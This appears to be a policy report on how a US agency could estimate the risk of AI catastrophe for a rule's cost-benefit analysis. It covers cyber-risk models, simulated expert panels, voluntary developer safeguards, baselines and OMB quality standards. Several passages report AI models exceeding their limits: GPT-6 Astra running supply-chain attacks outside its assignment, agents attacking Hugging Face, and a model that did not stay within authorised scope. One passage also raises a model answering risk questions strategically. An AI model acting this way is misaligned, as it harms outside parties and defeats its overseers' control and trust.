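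Expected damage fell in two of the simulated scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, but these results look like artefacts. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and replacing a skewed range with a symmetrical one lowers the average even if the attack has not changed. They wrote that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is also possible.

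*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a broader test of simulated experts, in which five language models estimate how often AI agents succeed at security tasks. It compares their estimates with measured success rates and simple averages, and the models with human panels. Two of the three benchmarks came out after the two frontier models' training cutoffs, so those models could not have memorised those results. But even perfect estimates would show only that language models can predict benchmark results. An agency would need an estimate of how benchmark results change the damage from real attacks, which nobody has measured.

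*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop with 22 experts, also warns that estimating AI risk with AI is circular and that a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Murray is one of the paper's authors, so some of its criticism comes from within the project. A simulated panel could help an agency decide which factors to ask people about, but its answers should not replace a human panel's in the main estimate.

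A more basic limitation is that none of the nine scenarios describes a $100 billion attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. In the larger of the two power-grid scenarios, about a million customers lose electricity and direct losses run to billions of dollars, but the attackers avoid greater damage for fear of retaliation. Jackson and colleagues argue that models covering only some of the possible scenarios are best understood as lower bounds on total risk.

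### Newer models and old losses

AI has improved considerably since the October 2025 simulations, in which the best Cybench result Murray and colleagues used was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that by May 2026 progress on the institute's cyber tasks was ahead of the earlier trend. The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from beginning to end. Jackson and colleagues welcome such tests as closer to real conditions than standard benchmarks.

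*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off for the Astra tests. The 29.2% figure reflects both Astra's ability and its willingness to exceed instructions, so it doesn't measure how often a criminal who ordered an attack would succeed.

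In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Like the biological thresholds, the designation comes with no probability.

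These developments make past losses a poor guide to the total hazard in 2027. Past losses can still help estimate the part that doesn't depend on AI, since NotPetya and WannaCry happened before attackers had frontier models. That part will become harder to estimate because, as Jackson and colleagues note, databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a role, and attackers are adopting AI in ways outsiders can't see. An agency would do better to estimate the no-AI hazard from losses before about 2023, then adjust for the economy's growing dependence on a few cloud and software companies.

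### Defenders have the same tools

Murray and colleagues model AI's help to attackers in detail but assume defences stay the same, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Some evidence supports this. They cite British government findings that working exploits often circulate within a week of a security update, while a tenth of devices may still lack the update four months later. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

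Defenders can also benefit from AI. BountyBench tests AI agents on both exploiting and repairing software flaws, and a software company can check its code before release with the same model an attacker would use. The benefit will probably be uneven. A large cloud provider can repair a flaw for millions of customers overnight, but a water utility may be unable to shut down old control equipment to update it. An agency should therefore estimate defenders' response separately for different targets, and allow for the possibility that AI reduces some kinds of cyber risk.

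### When failures are linked

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, and this is rarely justified in their view. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairwise correlations to estimate and ten inputs have 45.

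Suppose an attack has five stages and attackers complete each one half the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing all five is 3.1%. Now suppose half of the targets are weak and half are strong, and attackers have an 80% chance of completing each stage against a weak target and a 20% chance against a strong one. The average for each stage is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is 16.4%, about five times as high.

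SaferAI's method can capture this in principle because experts estimate the probability of each stage given success at the previous one. An attacker who has passed the first stage is probably facing a weak target, so the second-stage estimate should be 68%, not 50%. But experts would have to make that adjustment in their heads for every stage. The method also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although a technique that works will attract more criminals.

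Links between victims matter even more for a catastrophe. A thousand ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each add up to $1 billion, and doubling their number barely changes the chance of a single $100 billion event. One flaw in software that thousands of companies use could cause such an event even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

### A small model

An agency could combine the loss record with these considerations in a model with four inputs:

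hazard added by AI = r × 10^−α × (u × d − 1)

Here r is the annual rate, without AI, of attacks that cost more than $10 billion, and α is the slope of the exceedance curve, which converts r to the rate of attacks that cost more than $100 billion. The number of large attacks is multiplied by u when attackers use AI and defences don't change, and d is the share of those attacks that would still succeed after defenders adopt AI.

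If NotPetya is the only attack of its size in the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, r is 5% a year. With a slope of 1, the hazard without AI is 0.5% a year, which happens to match the lower bound implied by the 2015 Lloyd's scenario. If AI triples the number of large attacks and defenders then stop a third of them, the hazard doubles to 1% a year, so AI adds 0.5 percentage points.

The table changes one input at a time. The range for r is the 95% interval for a rate based on one event in 20 years. The tenfold range for u roughly reflects the gap between the human and simulated experts, and the ranges for α and d are illustrative.

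| Input | Central value | Range | Hazard added by AI, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of $10 billion attacks without AI (r) | 5% | 0.13% to 28% | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| Slope (α) | 1 | 1.5 to 0.5 | 0.16 to 1.6 |
| Increase from attackers' use of AI (u) | 3 | 1 to 10 | −0.17 to 2.8 |
| Share of attacks left after defenders adopt AI (d) | 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1.0 |

The estimate depends most on how much attackers' use of AI increases the risk, closely followed by the rate of large attacks without AI. If AI helped defenders but gave attackers no advantage, it would lower the risk. Setting every input to its worst value would imply nearly one catastrophe a year, so an agency should simulate the inputs together instead.

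With a slope of 1 and a maximum loss of about $1.7 trillion, the average qualifying attack would cost about $300 billion. Under the central estimate, AI would then add $1.5 billion a year in expected losses, and the example rule, which costs $500 million a year, would have to prevent a third of them to break even. If AI increased large attacks tenfold, the rule would have to prevent only 6%.

These figures are probably too high for the main analysis, because the NotPetya estimate covers worldwide losses. If Americans bore half of the losses from such attacks, an attack would have to cause $200 billion in losses worldwide to cause $100 billion in the US. At a slope of 1, this would halve every hazard in the example.

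To narrow the range, the agency could ask a human panel how much current models increase the chance of a $100 billion attack, first with today's defences and then with the defences the panel expects by the time a rule takes effect. The difference between the two answers would give a direct estimate of how much defenders gain, which none of the nine SaferAI scenarios provides.

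## How should developers' voluntary safety practices be counted?

Safety practices that developers would continue without a federal rule belong in the no-rule baseline, so their effects count as neither benefits nor costs of the rule. For example, if a developer already blocks requests for help with dangerous viruses and would keep doing so anyway, a rule requiring this would not prevent any additional epidemics involving its models. It would not add any cost either, because the company is already paying for the blocking.

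Applying this principle to frontier AI is difficult because analysts must predict how companies will behave over a decade, and those companies revise their safety practices several times a year.

### What federal guidance says

The 2003 circular's instruction to consider how the market will evolve is broad enough to include safety measures that firms take voluntarily. EPA's guidelines for economic analyses are more specific. They don't bind other agencies, and the current edition cites the 2023 version of the circular, but their reasoning on this point doesn't depend on which version is in force.

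Firms take voluntary measures to improve their public image, avoid regulation, reduce legal risk or get the benefits of joining a government programme, according to EPA. An agency should account for those measures in the baseline and state what it assumes about firms' future behaviour.

A developer's reason for adopting a voluntary safety measure affects how the agency should count it. Suppose a developer hires outside auditors in 2027. If it did so because customers demanded audits, the audits belong in the baseline. If it wanted to persuade the agency that a rule was unnecessary, it might dismiss the auditors once the agency dropped the rule, so the baseline should include the audits only for as long as they would last without the rule. If it was preparing to comply with the rule, the audits are an early effect of the rule, and the agency should count their benefits and costs.

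EPA allows an analysis to begin before a rule takes effect, in some cases as early as the date of the proposal or of the law authorising it, to capture early effects. It says that separating early compliance from voluntary action will probably be difficult, and suggests testing how much the result depends on the assumption used to separate them. This is especially hard for AI because developers are also responding to state legislatures, the European Union, private lawsuits and Congress. A practical compromise would be to list the practices in place just before the regulating agency announced that it was considering a rule, and treat later changes as uncertain.

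The agency must also make consistent assumptions about compliance. If it assumes that developers would follow only 70% of their own safety policies without a federal rule, it needs a reason to assume that they would follow 100% of the rule's requirements. For a 2008 rule on renovating buildings that contain lead paint, EPA assumed 75% compliance, based on the construction industry's record with earlier safety rules.

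### The automakers' braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 automakers with more than 99% of the US market pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had negotiated the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. NHTSA expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years sooner than a formal rule would. By the end of 2023, all 20 companies had met the pledge.

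But the pledge required little. In the institute's tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in one test or 5 in both. It did not have to detect pedestrians.

In 2024, NHTSA issued a binding standard requiring cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA assumed that nearly all new cars would have the necessary sensors anyway, so most of the cost it counted was for better software. It counted as benefits only the deaths and injuries that the better systems would prevent beyond those prevented by the voluntary ones. It still estimated that the standard would prevent about 360 deaths and 24,000 injuries a year, and that the benefits would far exceed the costs.

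Nearly every company had joined the pledge and kept it, but NHTSA's rule still had a large benefit because it required much stronger systems than the pledge did. An agency writing an AI rule should therefore look at what developers' practices achieve as well as how many developers have adopted them.

The comparison with AI has limits. NHTSA could count the cars that had the equipment and use crash records to measure how well it worked. Cars sold with automatic braking also normally keep it until they are scrapped, whereas an AI developer can weaken a safeguard for all its users overnight.

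### The consumer product test

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if following the voluntary one would "eliminate or adequately reduce" the risk and substantial compliance is likely. If an industry has already adopted a voluntary standard, the commission can issue a mandatory rule only after finding that the standard is inadequate or that too few products will comply.

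When the commission proposed limits on carbon monoxide from portable generators in 2023, it considered two voluntary standards. It judged one to be strong enough but followed by few manufacturers, and the other to be too weak.

The act wouldn't apply to most agencies that might regulate frontier AI, but its two questions are the right ones for a baseline. According to a 1981 congressional report on the act, the commission should measure compliance by the number of products that comply, not the number of manufacturers. The equivalent for AI is the share of the hazard that comes from models with safeguards. If four of five developers follow a practice but the fifth makes the model that attackers prefer, coverage is much lower than 80%.

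### What developers promised and did in 2026

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which state which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the developer would then apply. Developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

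The pledge had lasted about 29 months. If pledges like this one lasted 29 months on average and were equally likely to end at any time, a pledge made today would be in force for about a quarter of the next ten years. One abandoned pledge is far too little evidence for a firm estimate, but it shows that an agency can't assume such pledges will last a decade.

Developers' actions later in 2026 point the other way. In August, six months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and paused training of its most capable models again in September. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according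 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that developers sometimes give up revenue for safety when no law requires it. But a two-week pause covers only about 4% of a year, so even if it eliminated all risk while it lasted, it would barely change the annual hazard. The lasting benefit depends on whether the developer fixed the problem during the pause, which outsiders can't easily check.

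### The White House accord and federal testing

The broadest recent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four parts: internal controls on dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

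An agency should justify any assumption that the signatories will do everything in the accord. EPA takes the same approach to international agreements. It says that an analyst may include compliance in the baseline if firms would meet the standard on their own, but has to justify that prediction. Some of the accord may also add nothing to current practice, since many developers already have internal safety teams, according to Crowell & Moring.

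In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they kept the commitments President Biden obtained from them. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights from theft. The researchers relied on what the companies had disclosed, so a low score could reflect secrecy instead of inaction. Even so, their results give an agency a better starting point than the text of a new promise.

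Federal testing is also voluntary. Under a programme created by a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), which describes the programme, reports that the White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, an agency that lowered its risk estimate for both the framework and the existing evaluations would count the same tests twice.

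### Duties that are already law

Binding laws are easier to include in the baseline. EPA includes final state regulations and normally assumes that firms comply with them, but it keeps proposed federal rules out of the primary baseline. Even a rule that is only days old can affect the estimates. In March 2005, EPA issued a rule on power-plant pollution that would also reduce mercury, then issued a separate mercury rule five days later. EPA estimated a much smaller mercury reduction from the second rule than it would have if the first had not already been final.

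Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law makes a company's voluntary framework enforceable, but the company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

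New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027, including a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, but the main baseline should exclude it because it has not passed.

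The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They protect Americans only if developers use the same safeguards in both markets. That is likely for training and testing, which developers do once for each model, but less certain for filters that they can switch on or off by country.

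These laws mostly require developers to plan, test and disclose, and nobody has measured how much they reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Even if the agency includes them in the baseline, it therefore does not know how much risk to subtract. If the federal rule would override some state laws, the agency would also have to leave those laws' effects out of its estimate of the risk with the rule in place.

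### Models without safeguards

Developers can monitor and restrict a closed model because it runs on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it, and often remove its safeguards. The federal programme covers only closed models, at least for now, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American developers in August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt.

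This gap matters most for misuse because attackers can choose their model. Suppose 80% of attackers first try a closed model, and its safeguards stop half of them. If everyone who was stopped gave up, the hazard would fall by 40%. If half of those stopped instead switched to an open-weight model that worked equally well, the hazard would fall by only 20%.

Open-weight models are usually less capable than the most advanced closed models, but CNN reports that experts think they are only months behind. Suppose that in January 2028 a closed model becomes able to help someone start an epidemic, and that an open-weight model can do the same in September. The safeguards on the closed model would then reduce the risk a lot for eight months and much less afterward. The delay is still valuable because governments could use the time to improve DNA screening or prepare vaccines.

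Open-weight models affect loss of control differently than they affect misuse. A developer can lose control of a model during its own training or testing whether or not a rival has released open weights, and most of the 2026 incidents occurred in those settings. An agency should therefore estimate coverage separately for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control.

### Adjusting the hazard

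An agency can combine these considerations in a formula:

adjusted hazard = raw hazard × (1 − coverage × effectiveness × persistence)

The raw hazard is the annual probability of a catastrophe if developers had no voluntary safeguards. Coverage is the share of that hazard that comes from models whose developers use the safeguards. Effectiveness is the share of the covered hazard that the safeguards remove, after allowing for attackers who switch models. Persistence is the share of this protection that remains, averaged over the analysis period.

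Suppose the raw hazard is 1% a year, coverage is 0.8, effectiveness is 0.5 and persistence is 0.7. The safeguards remove 28% of the hazard (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7), which leaves 0.72% a year. If the protection lasts for the whole period, the safeguards remove 40%, which leaves 0.6% a year.

A persistence of 0.7 over ten years is equivalent to losing about 7% of the remaining protection each year, which would leave a little less than half at the end of the decade. All these values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for frontier AI.

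The adjustment affects the estimate less than the disagreement about the hazard itself does. If each of the three inputs could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, the adjusted hazard would range from 0.27% to 0.97%, a factor of less than four. The loss-of-control scenarios discussed earlier differ by a factor of 100. An agency would gain little from estimating persistence precisely while the raw hazard remained that uncertain.

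Voluntary practices matter much more if the rule would simply make them mandatory. Suppose a rule required the same developers to keep the same safeguards, and they complied fully. If the safeguards would have lasted anyway, the rule would have no benefit. If persistence without the rule would have been 0.7, the rule would lower the hazard from 0.72% to 0.6%. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that reduction is worth $1.2 billion a year, all from preventing developers from weakening their safeguards.

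Multiplying averages can also understate the hazard if safeguards weaken when the danger is greatest. Suppose that in the first half of the decade the raw hazard is 0.5% a year and persistence is 1, and that in the second half they are 1.5% and 0.4. The averages are still 1% and 0.7, but the adjusted hazard averages 0.78% a year instead of the 0.72% found by multiplying averages. Anthropic's revised policy makes this pattern plausible because the company is least committed to pausing when competition is closest. The pauses of 2026 suggest the opposite pattern, in which developers become more careful after serious incidents. An agency could calculate the hazard year by year under both assumptions.

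### Subtracting the same safeguards twice

The formula works only if the starting hazard excludes safeguards, and many published estimates include them. A forecaster asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe normally imagines developers that test their models and block some dangerous requests. If the agency then applies the formula to that forecast, it counts those safeguards twice.

Suppose experts estimate a hazard of 0.6% a year, assuming that today's safeguards continue. With the values above, that implies a raw hazard of 1%. If the agency expects persistence to be only 0.7, it should raise the experts' figure to 0.72%. If it mistook 0.6% for the raw hazard, it would instead lower the figure to 0.43%, which is 40% too low.

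The evidence in earlier sections varies in how far it reflects developers' safeguards. The 2025 laboratory trial measured uplift with safety classifiers off. A rate based on the incidents of 2025 and 2026 already reflects the controls that developers had at the time. The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament mix different assumptions about safeguards, so an agency can't correct them without knowing what each participant assumed.

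Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel to assume that existing practices would continue under "business as usual". The panel's 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities over five years therefore already accounts for the voluntary safeguards in place in late 2025, which included Anthropic's pause pledge but not the White House accord. Applying the formula with full persistence would cut the implied hazard from 4.8% to 2.9% a year without justification.

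With "pragmatic mitigations", the panel lowered its probability to 12%, or about 2.6% a year, 47% below the business-as-usual rate. It would be wrong to attribute the whole reduction to voluntary practices, because the scenario also includes government action, possibly including a rule like the one under analysis.

Crediting the whole difference to a rule would be equally wrong. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the largest reductions may partly reflect mitigations already under way, which belong in the baseline. They may also reflect experts' belief that some risks are easier to reduce, or the fact that higher probabilities have further to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

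An agency running its own elicitation could avoid the problem by asking each expert for three probabilities: one with no voluntary safeguards, one with today's safeguards kept in place, and one with the safeguards the expert expects without a new federal rule. The last answer is the no-rule baseline and needs no adjustment. Comparing it with the other two would show how much protection the expert attributes to current safeguards and whether the expert expects them to last.

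### Three possible baselines

Until an agency has those answers, it could use three alternative baselines. EPA recommends multiple baselines when no single description of the world without the rule is reasonable. EPA faced this problem in 2019, when it could not predict how many states would keep regulating waters that a federal rule would no longer protect. It also warns analysts to keep the number of baselines small and never to combine results from different ones.

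A **frozen** baseline assumes that developers keep the practices they have on a stated date. This is the easiest baseline to document because the agency can list the practices and the public can check the list. It also avoids guessing how companies' policies will change. Its weakness is that those policies changed several times in 2026 alone. An unchanged safeguard may also provide less protection as models improve.

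In the **eroding** baseline, developers gradually weaken their safeguards. The main argument for this baseline is competition. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while others get most of the benefit. Cooperation could reduce this pressure, but Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

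Federal oversight may weaken too. According to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. No statute guarantees that the testing programme will continue. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says the United States still lacks a predictable legal process for evaluating frontier models.

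Finally, if developers adopted some practices to avoid regulation, they would have less reason to keep them once the government had decided not to regulate, as the baseline assumes.

In the **strengthening** scenario, developers improve their safeguards without a new federal rule. The events of 2026 give this some support, since serious incidents led to pauses, tighter controls and the accord. State audit requirements and European enforcement will add pressure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from the federal government for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including watching for unexpected activity and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. Developers also have commercial reasons to improve, because an agent that attacks outside companies is hard to sell.

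The table applies the formula to two raw hazards. The last column uses the earlier example of a rule that costs $500 million a year and removes 20% of the remaining risk of a $1 trillion loss. For simplicity, the 20% is the same under every baseline.

| Baseline | Coverage | Effectiveness | Persistence | Adjusted hazard if raw hazard is 1% | Adjusted hazard if raw hazard is 0.4% | Annual benefit if raw hazard is 0.4% |
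|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60% | 0.24% | $480 million |
| Eroding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.72% | 0.29% | $576 million |
| Strengthening | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.37% | 0.15% | $296 million |

At a raw hazard of 1%, the rule's benefits exceed its cost under all three baselines, so the agency would not have to predict how developers will behave. At 0.4%, they do so only if safeguards erode. This would give an agency that wants to regulate an incentive to choose the eroding baseline, and a developer that opposes the rule an incentive to announce new commitments during the comment period. Showing the result under all three baselines would make both choices easier to see. The agency should also recheck its list of practices before the final rule, giving more weight to what developers have done since the proposal than to their new promises.

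## Would the estimates meet OMB's quality and peer-review standards?

OMB allows agencies to base estimates on expert judgement but sets rules for how they obtain, check and publish it. Most existing forecasts of AI catastrophe would need more checking before an agency could adopt them.

The rules come mainly from the Information Quality Act, a short provision that Congress added to a spending law in December 2000. It required OMB to write government-wide guidelines and required agencies to let people request corrections. *Strengthening the Information Quality Act to Improve Federally Disseminated Public Health Information* (Bakst, 2020) describes the act as a way for the public to check the soundness of agency science.

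### What the 2002 guidelines require

OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) divide quality into utility, integrity, and objectivity. Utility means that the information is useful to its intended users, including the public. Integrity means security against tampering. Objectivity is the hardest to satisfy, because the agency must both produce the information with sound statistical and research methods and present it completely and without bias.

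Information is "influential" if the agency can reasonably expect it to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. A hazard rate that determines whether a major rule passes would qualify, so the agency would have to make its analysis reproducible.

The guidelines don't cover opinions that an agency clearly presents as someone else's. An agency could therefore publish a list of experts' forecasts with few obligations. But if it multiplies one of those forecasts by a loss and reports the result as a benefit, it is using the forecast to support its own position.

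OMB discusses a similar case in which two agencies publish five peer-reviewed studies that nobody expects to affect policy. Years later, one agency bases a far-reaching rule on them. Before publishing the proposal, that agency must check whether each study's results could be reproduced. If a study fails, the agency can still use it by being open about the methods and disclosing its own robustness checks. An agency would have to check the Delphi study and the Forecasting Research Institute's work in the same way.

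For risks to health and safety, agencies must adopt or adapt the principles of a 1996 drinking-water law. These principles call for a central or expected estimate for each affected population, suitable upper and lower bounds, and an account of the main uncertainties. The agency must also cite peer-reviewed studies that fail to support its estimate. Omitting a relevant study could make the presentation incomplete, even if the study has not been peer reviewed. For example, an agency that cited the experts' 1.5% forecast for biological risk would need to discuss the laboratory trial that found no significant uplift.

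In 2006 OMB proposed more detailed technical standards for risk assessments, but withdrew them after the National Research Council called the proposal fundamentally flawed. In 2007 OMB issued general principles instead, which appear in the archived list of documents on the White House's *Information Policy* page. OMB has never set a minimum accuracy for probability estimates.

### What reproducibility means for a judgement

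OMB considers an analytic result reproducible if someone else could apply the same methods to the same data and get a similar answer. It tolerates less imprecision when the information is more important. The agency publishing the result does not have to repeat the analysis first, but it has to disclose enough for a qualified outsider to do so.

A pooled forecast can meet this standard. Anyone with the five answers from the earlier pooling example can replace the mean with the median and see that the rule no longer breaks even. OMB considers transparency more important for showing the public how much a result depends on the agency's choices than for catching errors.

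A second panel might give very different answers. Some commenters wanted OMB to require that other analyses confirm a result, but OMB thought this too strict because an RIA is often the only formal analysis of its subject. The experts' answers are original data, and agencies can decide with the relevant scientists which kinds of original data should be reproducible. OMB gives the radiation exposures after Chernobyl as an example of data that nobody could feasibly replicate. An elicitation is easier to repeat, although the second panel would have seen newer AI models and perhaps the first panel's results.

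The agency should still report how much a second panel's estimate might differ from the first. The middle half of the 77 forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's later biological survey ran from 0.005% to 1%. If forecasts follow a lognormal distribution, the geometric means of two panels of 77 would be within a factor of about 3.5 of each other 95% of the time. For panels of nine, the factor would be nearly 40. Publishing the data and code would make either panel's estimate reproducible in OMB's sense, but the nine-person estimate would be far less reliable.

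### When the baseline needs peer review

OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires an agency, before publishing influential scientific information, to have it reviewed by specialists who did not help produce it. Public comment is no substitute, because the best-qualified people may not comment.

The bulletin exempts the RIA, which other departments and OIRA already review, from peer review "except for underlying data and analytical models used". An agency would therefore still need peer review of the experts' answers, the pooling method and the model that converts forecasts to annual rates.

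Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" scientific assessments. OMB's definition of an assessment includes using "best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties", which fairly describes an AI baseline. An assessment is highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if other agencies have a significant interest in it. The earlier example rule costs exactly $500 million a year, so its cost alone would fall just short of the financial test. But the first federal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would still qualify, because it would certainly be novel and almost certainly controversial.

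Under the stricter review, the agency's own scientists cannot serve as reviewers, with rare exceptions. The agency must give reviewers enough information to understand the data and assumptions and, where feasible, invite public comment and hold a public meeting. Afterwards it must publish the reviewers' names, credentials and report, along with its written response. Reviewers can say whether the agency has described the uncertainty properly, but the agency makes the policy decision about how much precaution to take.

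A study published in a journal may still need another review. OMB generally presumes that the main findings of National Academies reports need no further review, so an agency could commission the Academies to produce or review its baseline. An agency head can also waive or postpone a review for a compelling reason.

The bulletin also exempts "actuarial" information, and an agency that bought its baseline from an insurer might try to claim this exemption. The claim would be weak, because the bulletin lists actuarial information alongside accounting, budget and financial data, and an insurer's estimate for an unprecedented event would rest largely on judgement.

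OMB advises agencies to finish peer review before they announce their regulatory options. AI forecasts reviewed that early could be out of date by the time the agency proposes a rule, so reviewers could approve the questions and the model before the agency collects its final answers.

OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019) tightened the system. According to Sidley's *New U.S. OMB Memo Changes Processes for Data in Agency Rulemakings* (2019), the memo directs agencies to expand peer review, give the public more access to data and ensure that analyses are reproducible, and most of the changes apply to influential information. The memo remained in effect after a change of administration, and OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023) contains OIRA's answers to agencies' questions about applying it.

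### Unlikely scenarios under the 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires agencies, where practicable, to publish the data and models behind influential information, including source code. Agencies must also document how uncertainty carries through their models and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance.

Opponents of an AI rule would probably cite a different passage, which allows agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or where these are "otherwise pertinent" to the agency's action. An AI catastrophe with a 0.1% annual hazard is highly unlikely in any given year.

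An expected-value calculation, however, weights the loss from a catastrophe by its probability, so it doesn't assume that the catastrophe will happen. The White House's two examples of what it objects to are a climate scenario that agencies used despite its implausible assumptions about coal, and a worst-case projection for right whales that the fisheries agency itself thought was very likely wrong. In both cases, the White House objects that an agency gave a worst case more weight than its probability justified. An agency could also argue that rare catastrophes are pertinent to a rule whose purpose is to prevent them.

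The objection is stronger when it concerns the inputs to the baseline. If an agency sets three independent inputs at values that each have only a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded, the chance that all three are that high is 0.1%. An agency could easily make this mistake by combining the highest loss-of-control scenario with eroding safeguards and an unusually large average loss. The agency should use expected values in the main estimate and show the high values separately.

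The order also requires agencies to be transparent about how likely their scenarios are. The three loss-of-control scenarios discussed earlier have no assigned probabilities. An agency that could not defend specific probabilities could report how much weight the highest scenario would need for the rule to break even. The example rule breaks even at 0.25% a year, so the 1% scenario would need a weight of about 17% if the rest went to the 0.1% scenario, or 24% if it went to the 0.01% scenario.

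The order applies to national-security and homeland-security functions only to the extent the agency head decides. An agency regulating AI-enabled weapons might use this discretion to avoid publishing a model, but the 2002 guidelines would still apply.

### How the existing sources compare

The grades below are judgements about whether an agency could rely on each kind of source in its current form. Reproducibility means an outsider could repeat the calculations.

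| Source | Transparency | Reproducibility | Independence | Peer review | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Untested |
| Forecasting tournament | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Mixed on short-term questions, untested on catastrophes |
| Biological-risk elicitation | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor on the few results known |
| Structured cyber model | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Untested |
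| Developer's self-assessment | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | No probabilities to test |

No one has shown that any source can estimate the probability of a catastrophe accurately. An agency can truthfully report a panel's average estimate as the panel's opinion, but it would need other evidence to use that figure as the actual risk.

Surveys and tournaments are the most transparent. Saeri and colleagues have put all their data online, so anyone can recalculate the Delphi panel's averages. The cyber model also sets out its steps and ranges. But its experts are simulated with a language model, which the developer can change or withdraw, so an outsider could repeat their estimates only if the researchers saved the prompts and answers.

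Journals have published the 2022 tournament and the 2016 wave of the AI Impacts survey, but the biological elicitation and the cyber model appear to have circulated mainly as preprints. A reviewer of the cyber model would have no accepted standard to apply. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, and that the methods used for reactors assume engineers can identify most of the ways a system might fail.

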